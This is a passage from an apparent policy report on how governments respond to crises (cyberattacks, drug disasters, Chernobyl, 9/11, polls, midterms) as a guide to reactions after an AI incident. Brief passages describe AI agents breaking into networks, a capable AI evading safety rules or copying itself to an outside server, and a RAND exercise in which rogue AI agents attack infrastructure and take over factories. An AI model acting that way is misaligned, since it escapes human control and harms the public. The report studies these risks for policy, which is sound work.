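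A month later, three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November a new majority did so by two votes to one. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (FCC, 2025), the commission called the ruling unlawful and ineffective. It preferred the companies' voluntary commitments to fix flaws faster, control access better and share more information. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the industry associations said the withdrawal would preserve the agility that companies need.

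The legal argument against the ruling is serious, because a law about who may order a wiretap is a weak basis for regulating every password in a company, and a court might well have struck the ruling down. The claim that the ruling was ineffective is harder to accept, because by the FCC's own account the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the ruling told companies to fix. The companies may have fixed them since, but the FCC gave up the ruling that would have let it require them to.

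Anne Neuberger, then a White House cyber official, asked British counterparts whether their stricter telecoms rules would have prevented the attack. They said they would have found and contained it faster. This is a modest claim, and they had an interest in defending their own rules. Another former American official pointed out that heavily regulated companies also get hacked.

In September 2026, two senior senators, one from each party, introduced a bill in response to Salt Typhoon. It would set up a working group to write voluntary best practices within 18 months of the bill becoming law (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). If it had become law that day, the practices would have been due in March 2028, three and a half years after the public learned of the hacks.

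### Europe's broader and slower law

The European Union has gone furthest in making cybersecurity compulsory. Its NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, sets minimum standards in 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and public administration, and requires organisations to report serious incidents. The directive resulted from a review of its 2016 predecessor. The European Commission proposed it three days after the SolarWinds attack was disclosed, too soon for the attack to have prompted it.

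An EU directive binds organisations only after each country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was October 17, 2024, and the European Commission sent warning letters to the 23 of 27 member states that missed it. By May 2025, 19 still had not finished, and some months later it was down to eight, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*. In July 2026 the Commission took the last four (France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) to court and asked for daily fines. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* notes that countries rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law before the court rules.

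The EU took more than three and a half years to get binding rules in place in 23 countries, and it has already proposed amendments to make them clearer and easier to follow. That is slow, but in roughly the same time the United States has not finished a rule on reporting cyberattacks.

### Why so many warnings changed so little

Cyberattacks are now so common that a new one may cause little alarm. Officials quoted in CyberScoop's *Officials worry Salt Typhoon apathy is killing momentum* suspect that years of data breaches, and of companies selling personal data, have left Americans numb. New Jersey's cybersecurity chief said that people there ask why they should care if China knows what numbers they call. Laura Galante, a former intelligence official, said that if 50 Chinese spies were sitting in a phone company's offices, there would be a full-scale effort to remove them. The Colonial shutdown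 was easier to see because filling stations closed. This fits Birkland's view that rare, visible events attract the most attention. But in Colonial's case a regulator was also ready to act, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the alarm mattered.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Intelligence agencies protect their sources, companies fear lawsuits, and both may want to watch the intruders before revealing that they have detected them. Customers and legislators then hear about a breach late and in fragments, so the hacked organizations have the most influence over how everyone else understands it.

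Disputed attribution can delay sanctions, since a government has to know who attacked before it can impose them. It is less of an obstacle to security rules, because a company can replace a weak password without knowing who might use it. TSA's rules would have made just as much sense if a foreign army had attacked Colonial. Attribution matters more for deciding who pays for the damage. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and many of them refused, arguing that a Russian attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023.

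The hardest problem to fix is that much of the cost falls on people who could not have prevented the breach. As an invented example, suppose a software company could spend $5 million to prevent a breach that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost the company $20 million and its customers $200 million. The spending would save $22 million on average, but only $2 million of that would go to the company, so the company does not spend the money. If a rival is then hacked and the company doubles its estimate of the risk to 20%, it would still save itself only $4 million, less than the $5 million it would have to spend. Nuclear utilities policed one another after Three Mile Island because another meltdown could have closed all their plants, but a breach at one software company rarely shuts down its competitors.

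### The rules by the five tests

| Measure | Prompt | Binding | Aimed at the cause | Large enough | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal software order, 2021 | Yes | On agencies and their suppliers | Yes | No, most buyers are private | Partly |
| Pipeline directives | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially once revised | Yes for pipelines | So far, with renewals |
| CIRCIA | No | Not yet | Partly; reports help others defend themselves | Covers many organisations but asks little | Too early to say |
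| FCC ruling | Yes | Yes, for ten months | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| NIS2 | No | Yes, where countries have adopted it | Yes | Probably the closest | Too early to say |

Only the pipeline directives come close to passing every test, and only if the danger is another pipeline shutdown. They are far too small to address the danger of attacks on infrastructure generally. The quick American measures covered few organisations or did not last, while the broadest laws took years. Immediate relief was often better, as when agencies disconnected the SolarWinds software on the day of the disclosure.

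### Why AI incidents look more like these

A software flaw exists wherever the software is installed, and nobody has a complete list of those places, whereas a reactor accident starts in one building. SolarWinds' customers ran the tainted update for months before anyone noticed. AI models also run in many places at once and can do harm far from the people operating them. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into other organisations' networks.

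Dangerous software is also easy to steal and reuse. Within three months after the NSA's tool leaked, two governments had built it into attacks that spread around the world. The stolen weights of a frontier model could spread the same way.

Unlike reactors, hackers also look for ways around new safety rules, and a capable AI system might too. Senator Ted Cruz, who co-sponsored the telecoms bill, argues that rigid mandates quickly become outdated. TSA addressed this problem by specifying the required results and letting companies choose the methods. Doing the same for AI would require regulators who could tell whether a developer had achieved a required result, such as a model that cannot copy itself to an outside server. That is much harder to check than whether a pipeline can keep running without its office network.

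AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. CIRCIA has to reach about 316,000 organisations, and TSA regulated about 100 companies within three weeks. An agency could act as fast as TSA did against an AI danger if Congress had already given it clear emergency powers over frontier AI companies and enough expert staff to use them.

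## Comparisons across many disasters and countries

People who try to predict how governments would respond to an AI incident usually start from a short list of famous crises, such as Three Mile Island, the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the largest cyberattacks. Kidd (2022), for instance, asked in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* whether the responses to COVID-19 and Hiroshima are an appropriate guide. These cases may be useful examples, but famous crises are an unusual sample, so nobody can tell from them alone how often a shock leads to decisive action.

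### Why famous cases mislead

Crises tend to become famous because they did enormous damage or because a major reform followed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose governments respond decisively to 20 of 200 serious crises, and historians write about those 20 and 10 others that were especially dramatic. Their readers would find decisive action in two thirds of the 30 cases, when the true rate is 10%.

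Prevented crises bias the record in the opposite direction. When an official notices an early sign and fixes the problem, no disaster follows, so a list of disasters leaves out the small warnings that led to effective action. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

To find out whether disasters change policy, researchers have to compare many countries, including some that had few disasters and some where policy did not change. Even a complete list of crises would not show what the crises caused. If a third of countries improve their flood defences within five years of a serious flood, but a third of countries without a flood also improve theirs over five years, the floods probably made little difference. A historian of one flooded country would see only a flood followed by a reform, so the flood might seem to have caused it.

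### Natural disasters and prevention in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison for 85 countries. They used reports that governments wrote under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year United Nations plan to reduce the harm from natural disasters. Governments graded themselves from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, education and preparedness. The researchers measured policy change as the difference between each country's average grade for 2007–2011 and its average for 2011–2015.

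They then looked up how many natural disasters each country had in 2007–2011, how many people those disasters killed and affected, and how much they cost. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, because a flood that would be unusual in one country is routine in another. If disasters push governments to act, countries that had just been through unusually bad years should have improved their grades more than the others.

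Most countries reported some improvement, typically about 0.2 points, but those hit harder by disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. This was true for all four measures of disaster, and whether 2007–2011 was compared with a 10-year or a 40-year average. Income levels made little difference. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average, partly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its grades did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and its grades rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study. The largest rise, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

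The grades are the weakest part of the study. A government whose warning system has just failed may grade itself more harshly than one whose system nobody has tested, which could explain why the relationship was slightly negative. The grades also leave out some reforms. After the tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, but it still scored zero for change.

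Another problem is that the disasters happened during the same years as the first set of grades. Suppose a country gives itself a 2 in its first report, suffers a terrible flood, reforms quickly and gives itself a 4 in the next three reports. Its average is 3 for the first period and 4 for the second, so the measured change is 1 instead of 2. If the country skipped the first report, the measured change is zero. The method is therefore likely to miss some of the fastest reforms.

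Countries also learn from one another's disasters. Germany permanently closed eight reactors in 2011 because of the Fukushima accident in Japan. If a disaster improves policy in many countries at once, comparing the worst-hit countries with the rest will not detect the improvement.

Most of the disasters in the study were also fairly ordinary, since a flood that killed ten people was large enough to count. An AI warning shot would probably be new to governments. The study is good evidence that more damage does not reliably lead to more prevention, but much weaker evidence about a rare and surprising event.

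### Emergency powers, deaths and rights

Governments often respond to a disaster by declaring a state of emergency. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter from a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. At least 125 governments declared one during the COVID-19 pandemic.

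*State of Emergency* reports that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when the constitution makes it easy. Easier rules do not lead to more emergencies over political turmoil, but economic crises do. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to act unlawfully, and there were more unlawful emergencies after political turmoil than after natural disasters. An AI incident that a government blamed on domestic enemies might therefore be more dangerous to constitutional government than one that everybody regarded as an accident.

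The usual justification for emergency powers is that they save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested this on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They included a country in a given year only if disasters affected at least one in a thousand of its people. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and what it could then do, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Then they compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government.

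Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this pattern. Rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. The researchers had not expected the result on deaths, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

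The pattern did not differ significantly between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not, although the estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise. This casts doubt on the explanation, because if misuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, the pattern should be stronger when governments are using those powers. Countries whose constitutions grant sweeping powers may instead have more deaths because their governments protect people badly in other ways. The study does not support the claim that broader powers save lives, and neither does V-Dem's comparison of COVID-19 death rates.

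The emergency powers that worked well for the Fed in 2008 and for TSA after the Colonial Pipeline attack were much narrower than the ones Bjørnskov and Voigt studied, and did not let either agency suspend anyone's rights. A law that let a regulator order a company to shut down a dangerous AI model would be closer to the Fed's and TSA's powers.

### The drug law of 1962

An average can obscure a few great successes. One of the clearest cases of decisive action followed a disaster that the United States had mostly avoided.

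Companies sold thalidomide, a sedative, in more than 40 countries in the late 1950s, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. It caused about 10,000 birth defects. American law already required proof that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly rejected the manufacturer's evidence. The drug never went on sale in the United States. But the company had distributed it, supposedly for research, to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to as many as 20,000 patients. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports 17 American cases of birth defects.

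The near miss was almost forgotten. It changed the law because a senator who needed public support for a drug bill publicized it. In an interview, FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that a cardiologist who had seen the injured babies in Europe told Congress about them that spring, but only a couple of news reports followed. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced his bill in 1961, but the industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In July 1962 Kefauver and his staff leaked to The Washington Post the story of Kelsey's resistance, and the paper put it on the front page. Congress passed the bill on October 10.

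The law required manufacturers to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked. It also required patients' consent to experiments and gave the FDA more control over those experiments. A drug could no longer reach the market automatically just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

This was decisive action by the five tests. It was prompt and binding, it applied to every new drug, and its main requirements are still in force. It was less closely aimed at the thalidomide problem. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that drugs work would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver's original concerns were high prices and questionable advertising, and the final law left out the price controls. This fits Romano's account of crisis laws. But the new rules on experiments dealt directly with the way thalidomide had reached American patients.

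The law also had a downside. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, FDA approvals of new drugs fell from about 46 a year before the law to about 16 a year in the following decade. Critics complained that the law discouraged research and raised prices. Some of the fall was intended, because the law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so the figures do not show how many good drugs patients lost.

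### When a shock leads to an international agreement

No country can control AI alone, so the response to a warning shot may depend on treaties. Four conditions seem to help a shock lead to a treaty: people agree on what caused it, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable remedy exists. It also helps if an international body that governments trust can bring them together. Four well-known cases fit these conditions only roughly.

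| Event | Cause agreed | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Remedy available | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Little to negotiate | Mostly national | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Not when governments signed | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | On warnings, less on safety rules | On warnings | Two treaties in 1986, a safety treaty in 1994 |
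| COVID-19, 2020 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force |

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On May 21 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries drafted both between July 21 and August 15. Governments adopted them on September 26, five months after the explosion. The warning treaty took effect a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

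Much of the treaty's content had been worked out before Chernobyl. In May 1984, experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met to work out how neighbouring countries should warn each other of a radioactive leak. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) told governments to report the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather and any protective measures, and to keep a contact point open around the clock. The treaty includes all of these provisions, and the IAEA Bulletin (1986) confirms that the board told the drafters to take the guidelines into account. The guidelines had been voluntary, and Chernobyl made governments willing to turn them into law.

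Both treaties of 1986 deal with relief, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional. In September 1986, governments also considered IAEA resolution text that called on them to examine binding safety standards and noted the idea of agency staff checking compliance. Governments did not adopt a safety treaty to prevent accidents until June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* describes it as an "incentive convention", meaning it relies on encouragement and review by other countries instead of penalties.

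Whether governments' interests were aligned after Chernobyl depended on the policy being considered. Governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to warn their neighbours, but they would have lost some control over their own industries by giving foreign inspectors power over reactors. After an AI incident, governments might similarly agree within months to report accidents to one another but take many years to agree on limits for frontier models.

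The ozone case fits the four conditions even less well. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had found a hole. Governments signed a general treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Negotiations on limiting CFCs were already under way when that warning shot came, so nobody can say exactly how much difference the discovery made.

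Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. About two weeks later, an expedition announced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. Replacements for CFCs were also not ready for all the main uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had expected them to take years to develop, and did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988.

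Governments dealt with this uncertainty by starting with a modest binding limit. The protocol they signed in 1987 required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, so the protocol would have failed the test of being large enough if governments had stopped there. But it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and provided for regular reviews of the science. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for wealthy countries. They have since eliminated about 98% of the substances the protocol covers.

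Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter. A better test would include shocks that met every condition but produced no treaty, and treaties that governments signed without a shock.

### September 11 and Sputnik

In each successful case, governments had a draft or a negotiation to build on. But a draft does not guarantee success (the gun bill after the Sandy Hook shooting failed), and it can also speed up a bad response.

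The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to one of the fastest and largest government responses in American history. Congress authorised military force within three days. On October 7 the war began in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, had its bases. By the end of November the government had widened its surveillance powers and created the Transportation Security Administration. Some measures directly addressed how the attacks were carried out, such as stronger cockpit doors, which would have made the planes much harder to seize.

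After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency used a new surveillance law to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board said it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended it the next year. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks, and the war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. In a Washington Post poll that August, 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, had been personally involved in the attacks, but the official commission later found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda to attack the United States.

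The US government knew within days who had carried out the September 11 attacks, so a lack of evidence does not explain why it later invaded Iraq, which was not responsible. Some officials already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and the public was easier to persuade because it was frightened. An AI incident would give officials a similar opportunity to act against a rival country or an unpopular company, and the public would usually find the evidence harder to follow.

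A shock can also speed up the dangerous activity itself. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States increased spending on science and education, and in 1958 it created NASA and a military research agency now called DARPA. Many Americans concluded that a country able to launch a satellite must also be far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000.

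The United States and the Soviet Union did sign the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not until 1967, ten years after Sputnik. If a rival's AI system caused the next shock, governments could again misjudge how far ahead the rival was, and they might have much less than ten years to correct the mistake.

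## What surveys and elections show about public pressure

After Sputnik and the attacks of September 11, frightened voters gave American politicians a reason to act quickly. An AI incident would create lasting pressure for prevention only if voters rewarded politicians for preventing harm. After natural disasters, Americans have mostly rewarded them for things other than prevention.

### Votes for relief

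*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether the president's party gained votes in US counties where federal disaster spending rose. It covered the country's 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, it totaled the spending in the three years before an election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers. The vote comparison adjusted for disaster damage and national swings.

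The party gained votes from relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, and not when it went to local governments as grants for work such as clearing debris.

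Yet preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising it by 1% over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including damage prevented in later years, they valued each dollar at about $15. The $7.37 estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly $1.60 to $13, but even at the low end the spending paid for itself within one cycle.

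Presidents spent as if they knew what voters wanted:

| Election | Relief per person in the previous three years | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures are in 2008 dollars and leave out grants to firefighters, which grew after 2001 mainly because of terrorism.

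A big enough shock can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control, including many who lived nowhere near the levees. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. Some of that drop came from a change in the question, which now counted only first choices, but interest had clearly faded in under three years.

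### Whether voters dislike prevention or never hear about it

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure". They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

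These opinions changed fairly little when people read opposing arguments. Each person read nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. People also rewarded a hypothetical governor more for spending on prevention than for spending on relief.

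Survey respondents can praise prevention without giving anything up, and these respondents were not a random sample of Americans. Votes on real ballot measures are better evidence. Gilens and colleagues found that measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures.

Both studies can be right if voters want prevention but don't find out who provided it. Voters notice relief more easily because it comes with television coverage and a cheque, while a levee that holds doesn't make the news. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a study that also traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits, rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may also misread voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators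 who believe this have little reason to advertise prevention, so voters don't hear about work they might reward.

The comparison with levees is loose, because rules for AI companies cost taxpayers very little. But voters would be just as unlikely to notice an AI incident that a rule had prevented. That kind of pressure favours prompt measures over lasting ones, because a politician could expect the most credit for passing a law soon after an incident, when people were paying attention, and very little for funding the inspectors five years later.

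### Opinion before and after July 2026

The most direct recent evidence on AI is a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. It ran from September 24 to 28, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

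The figures were already about that high before the breach. In February, 63% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) got 71% in a poll from May 9 to 11. The three pollsters worded the question differently, and Pew's respondents could answer "not sure", which 16% did. These differences could hide small changes, but a large rise in alarm over the summer should have shown up in the September figure, and it did not.

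Over a longer period, the trend depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying so rose most between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%, as ChatGPT spread. After three more years of news about AI, it was still 52% in late June 2026. Answers to other questions were growing more negative before July. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

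None of the pollsters behind these surveys asked the same question just before July and again just after, which would have been the clearest test. On this evidence, the incidents of 2026 more likely continued a trend than started one.

They may have coincided with a growing split between the parties. In YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast, a gap of 22. This is only a hint, because different pollsters can get different gaps. But by the autumn President Trump was arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and voters often follow their party's leader on issues they have not thought much about.

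An experiment could separate the effect of an AI incident from that of other news. Researchers would show a random half of their sample a report of an incident, ask everyone about regulation, and interview them again a month later to see how much of any difference between the two halves remained. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be chance. The experiment would still understate the effect of a real disaster, because people would hear about it for weeks and some would live through it.

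### Concern and priority

Americans give pessimistic answers to almost any question about AI. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly, according to Semafor.

Many people also worry about human survival. In a YouGov poll, 41% were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question didn't specify AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

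In that poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but they count against the idea that a warning shot would work by convincing people that the danger is real. Many voters already say they believe it is, and this barely affects what they want politicians to work on. Some of them may think nothing can be done, and others may not mean what they say.

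### AI in the midterm elections

The elections of November 3, 2026 tested whether this had changed. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). In Gallup's pre-election survey, the leading issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

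AI came last in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said just 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in CBS News exit polls. These results are compatible, since a voter who would probably pick prices as their single reason may still call a data centre planned nearby a major factor.

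Legislators have more reason to worry about voters who decide on AI alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these voters make up 1% of the electorate in a race and 80% of them back the same candidate. That candidate's margin improves by 0.6 points, which could change the result only in a very close race.

Voters were much more decisive when AI itself was on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres and similar developments. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or objected to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These contests probably took place where opposition was already strong, so the results would overstate opposition elsewhere.

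Politicians seem to have noticed public opposition to data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, pointed out that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Only the Pennsylvania governor won. Mamo took the shift as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling.

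Alarm about AI can turn into public pressure, but in 2026 it did so most clearly over data centres. Voters complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless". A local ban does little to reduce the risk that developers will lose control of a frontier model, because the company can build in the next county and train the same model there. If enough places refused, the shortage of sites could slow AI development, even if voters had other aims. A warning shot might strengthen these campaigns before it led to any rule about the models themselves.

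### From public opinion to legislation

Even very popular measures can fail. Polls in early 2013 found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but the Senate still rejected the proposal that followed the Sandy Hook shooting. The polls could not measure how many senators feared losing their seats over the vote, or how hard opponents would fight.

Congressional offices do not expect to lose many seats over AI. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a survey of senior congressional staff, 93% named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 6% named AI and data centres. Judging by the polls since then, they were about right on AI as a national issue.

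Voters who want stricter AI rules may also see little point in punishing their party by voting for the other one. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Either party could change this by taking up the issue after an incident.

The industry, by contrast, has clear goals. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, described the message of some AI leaders as "regulate us" but "don't really do too much". Penniman is an opponent, but the money gives legislators a reason to prefer mild rules, and opinion polls do not capture that incentive.

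Survey questions also tend to leave out trade-offs. About 8 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, an answer that could come from people who want a halt to frontier training or just a short safety checklist. About half said the same about promoting innovation, so many people want both. These answers don't show how many would give up better AI products or accept slower growth to get more control, the sacrifices that Downs expected to end public enthusiasm.

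Surveys also cannot show which bills legislative leaders will bring to a vote, and this became harder to predict when control of the Senate changed in November. Public pressure matters less where officials can act without a new law. For example, TSA issued binding rules within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, without waiting for evidence that voters considered cybersecurity a priority.

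## What crisis exercises and emergency plans show

Researchers have used tabletop exercises to study what officials might do in a serious AI incident. Officials or experts play the people who would manage the crisis. A facilitator tells them what has happened, they discuss what to do, and the facilitator moves the story forward. Observers note what the players decide, where they disagree and what they wish they had.

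### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

The largest published series of crisis exercises comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says RAND ran 52 exercises on nine scenarios in about a year.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the scenario closest to a warning shot. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

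All four groups got stuck on attribution. If China had attacked, the players wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if an AI system had gone rogue, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. The government could hardly do both, though a few measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

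The players also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which ones were at risk, what harm a shutdown would do, or how the government could coordinate it with the companies that built and ran the machines. They thought the United States had no workable plan. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous robots, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

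The facilitator asked how to prevent another attack. Smith and colleagues list the capabilities and plans that the players asked for, including backup systems, a private channel to Beijing and ways to counterattack the AI. Nothing on the list would limit the training of frontier models, and one plan would keep AI research going so that the country could build AI defences. People who have two hours and a spreading attack to deal with will naturally think about containment first, but the list doesn't support the expectation that such an attack would lead to a halt.

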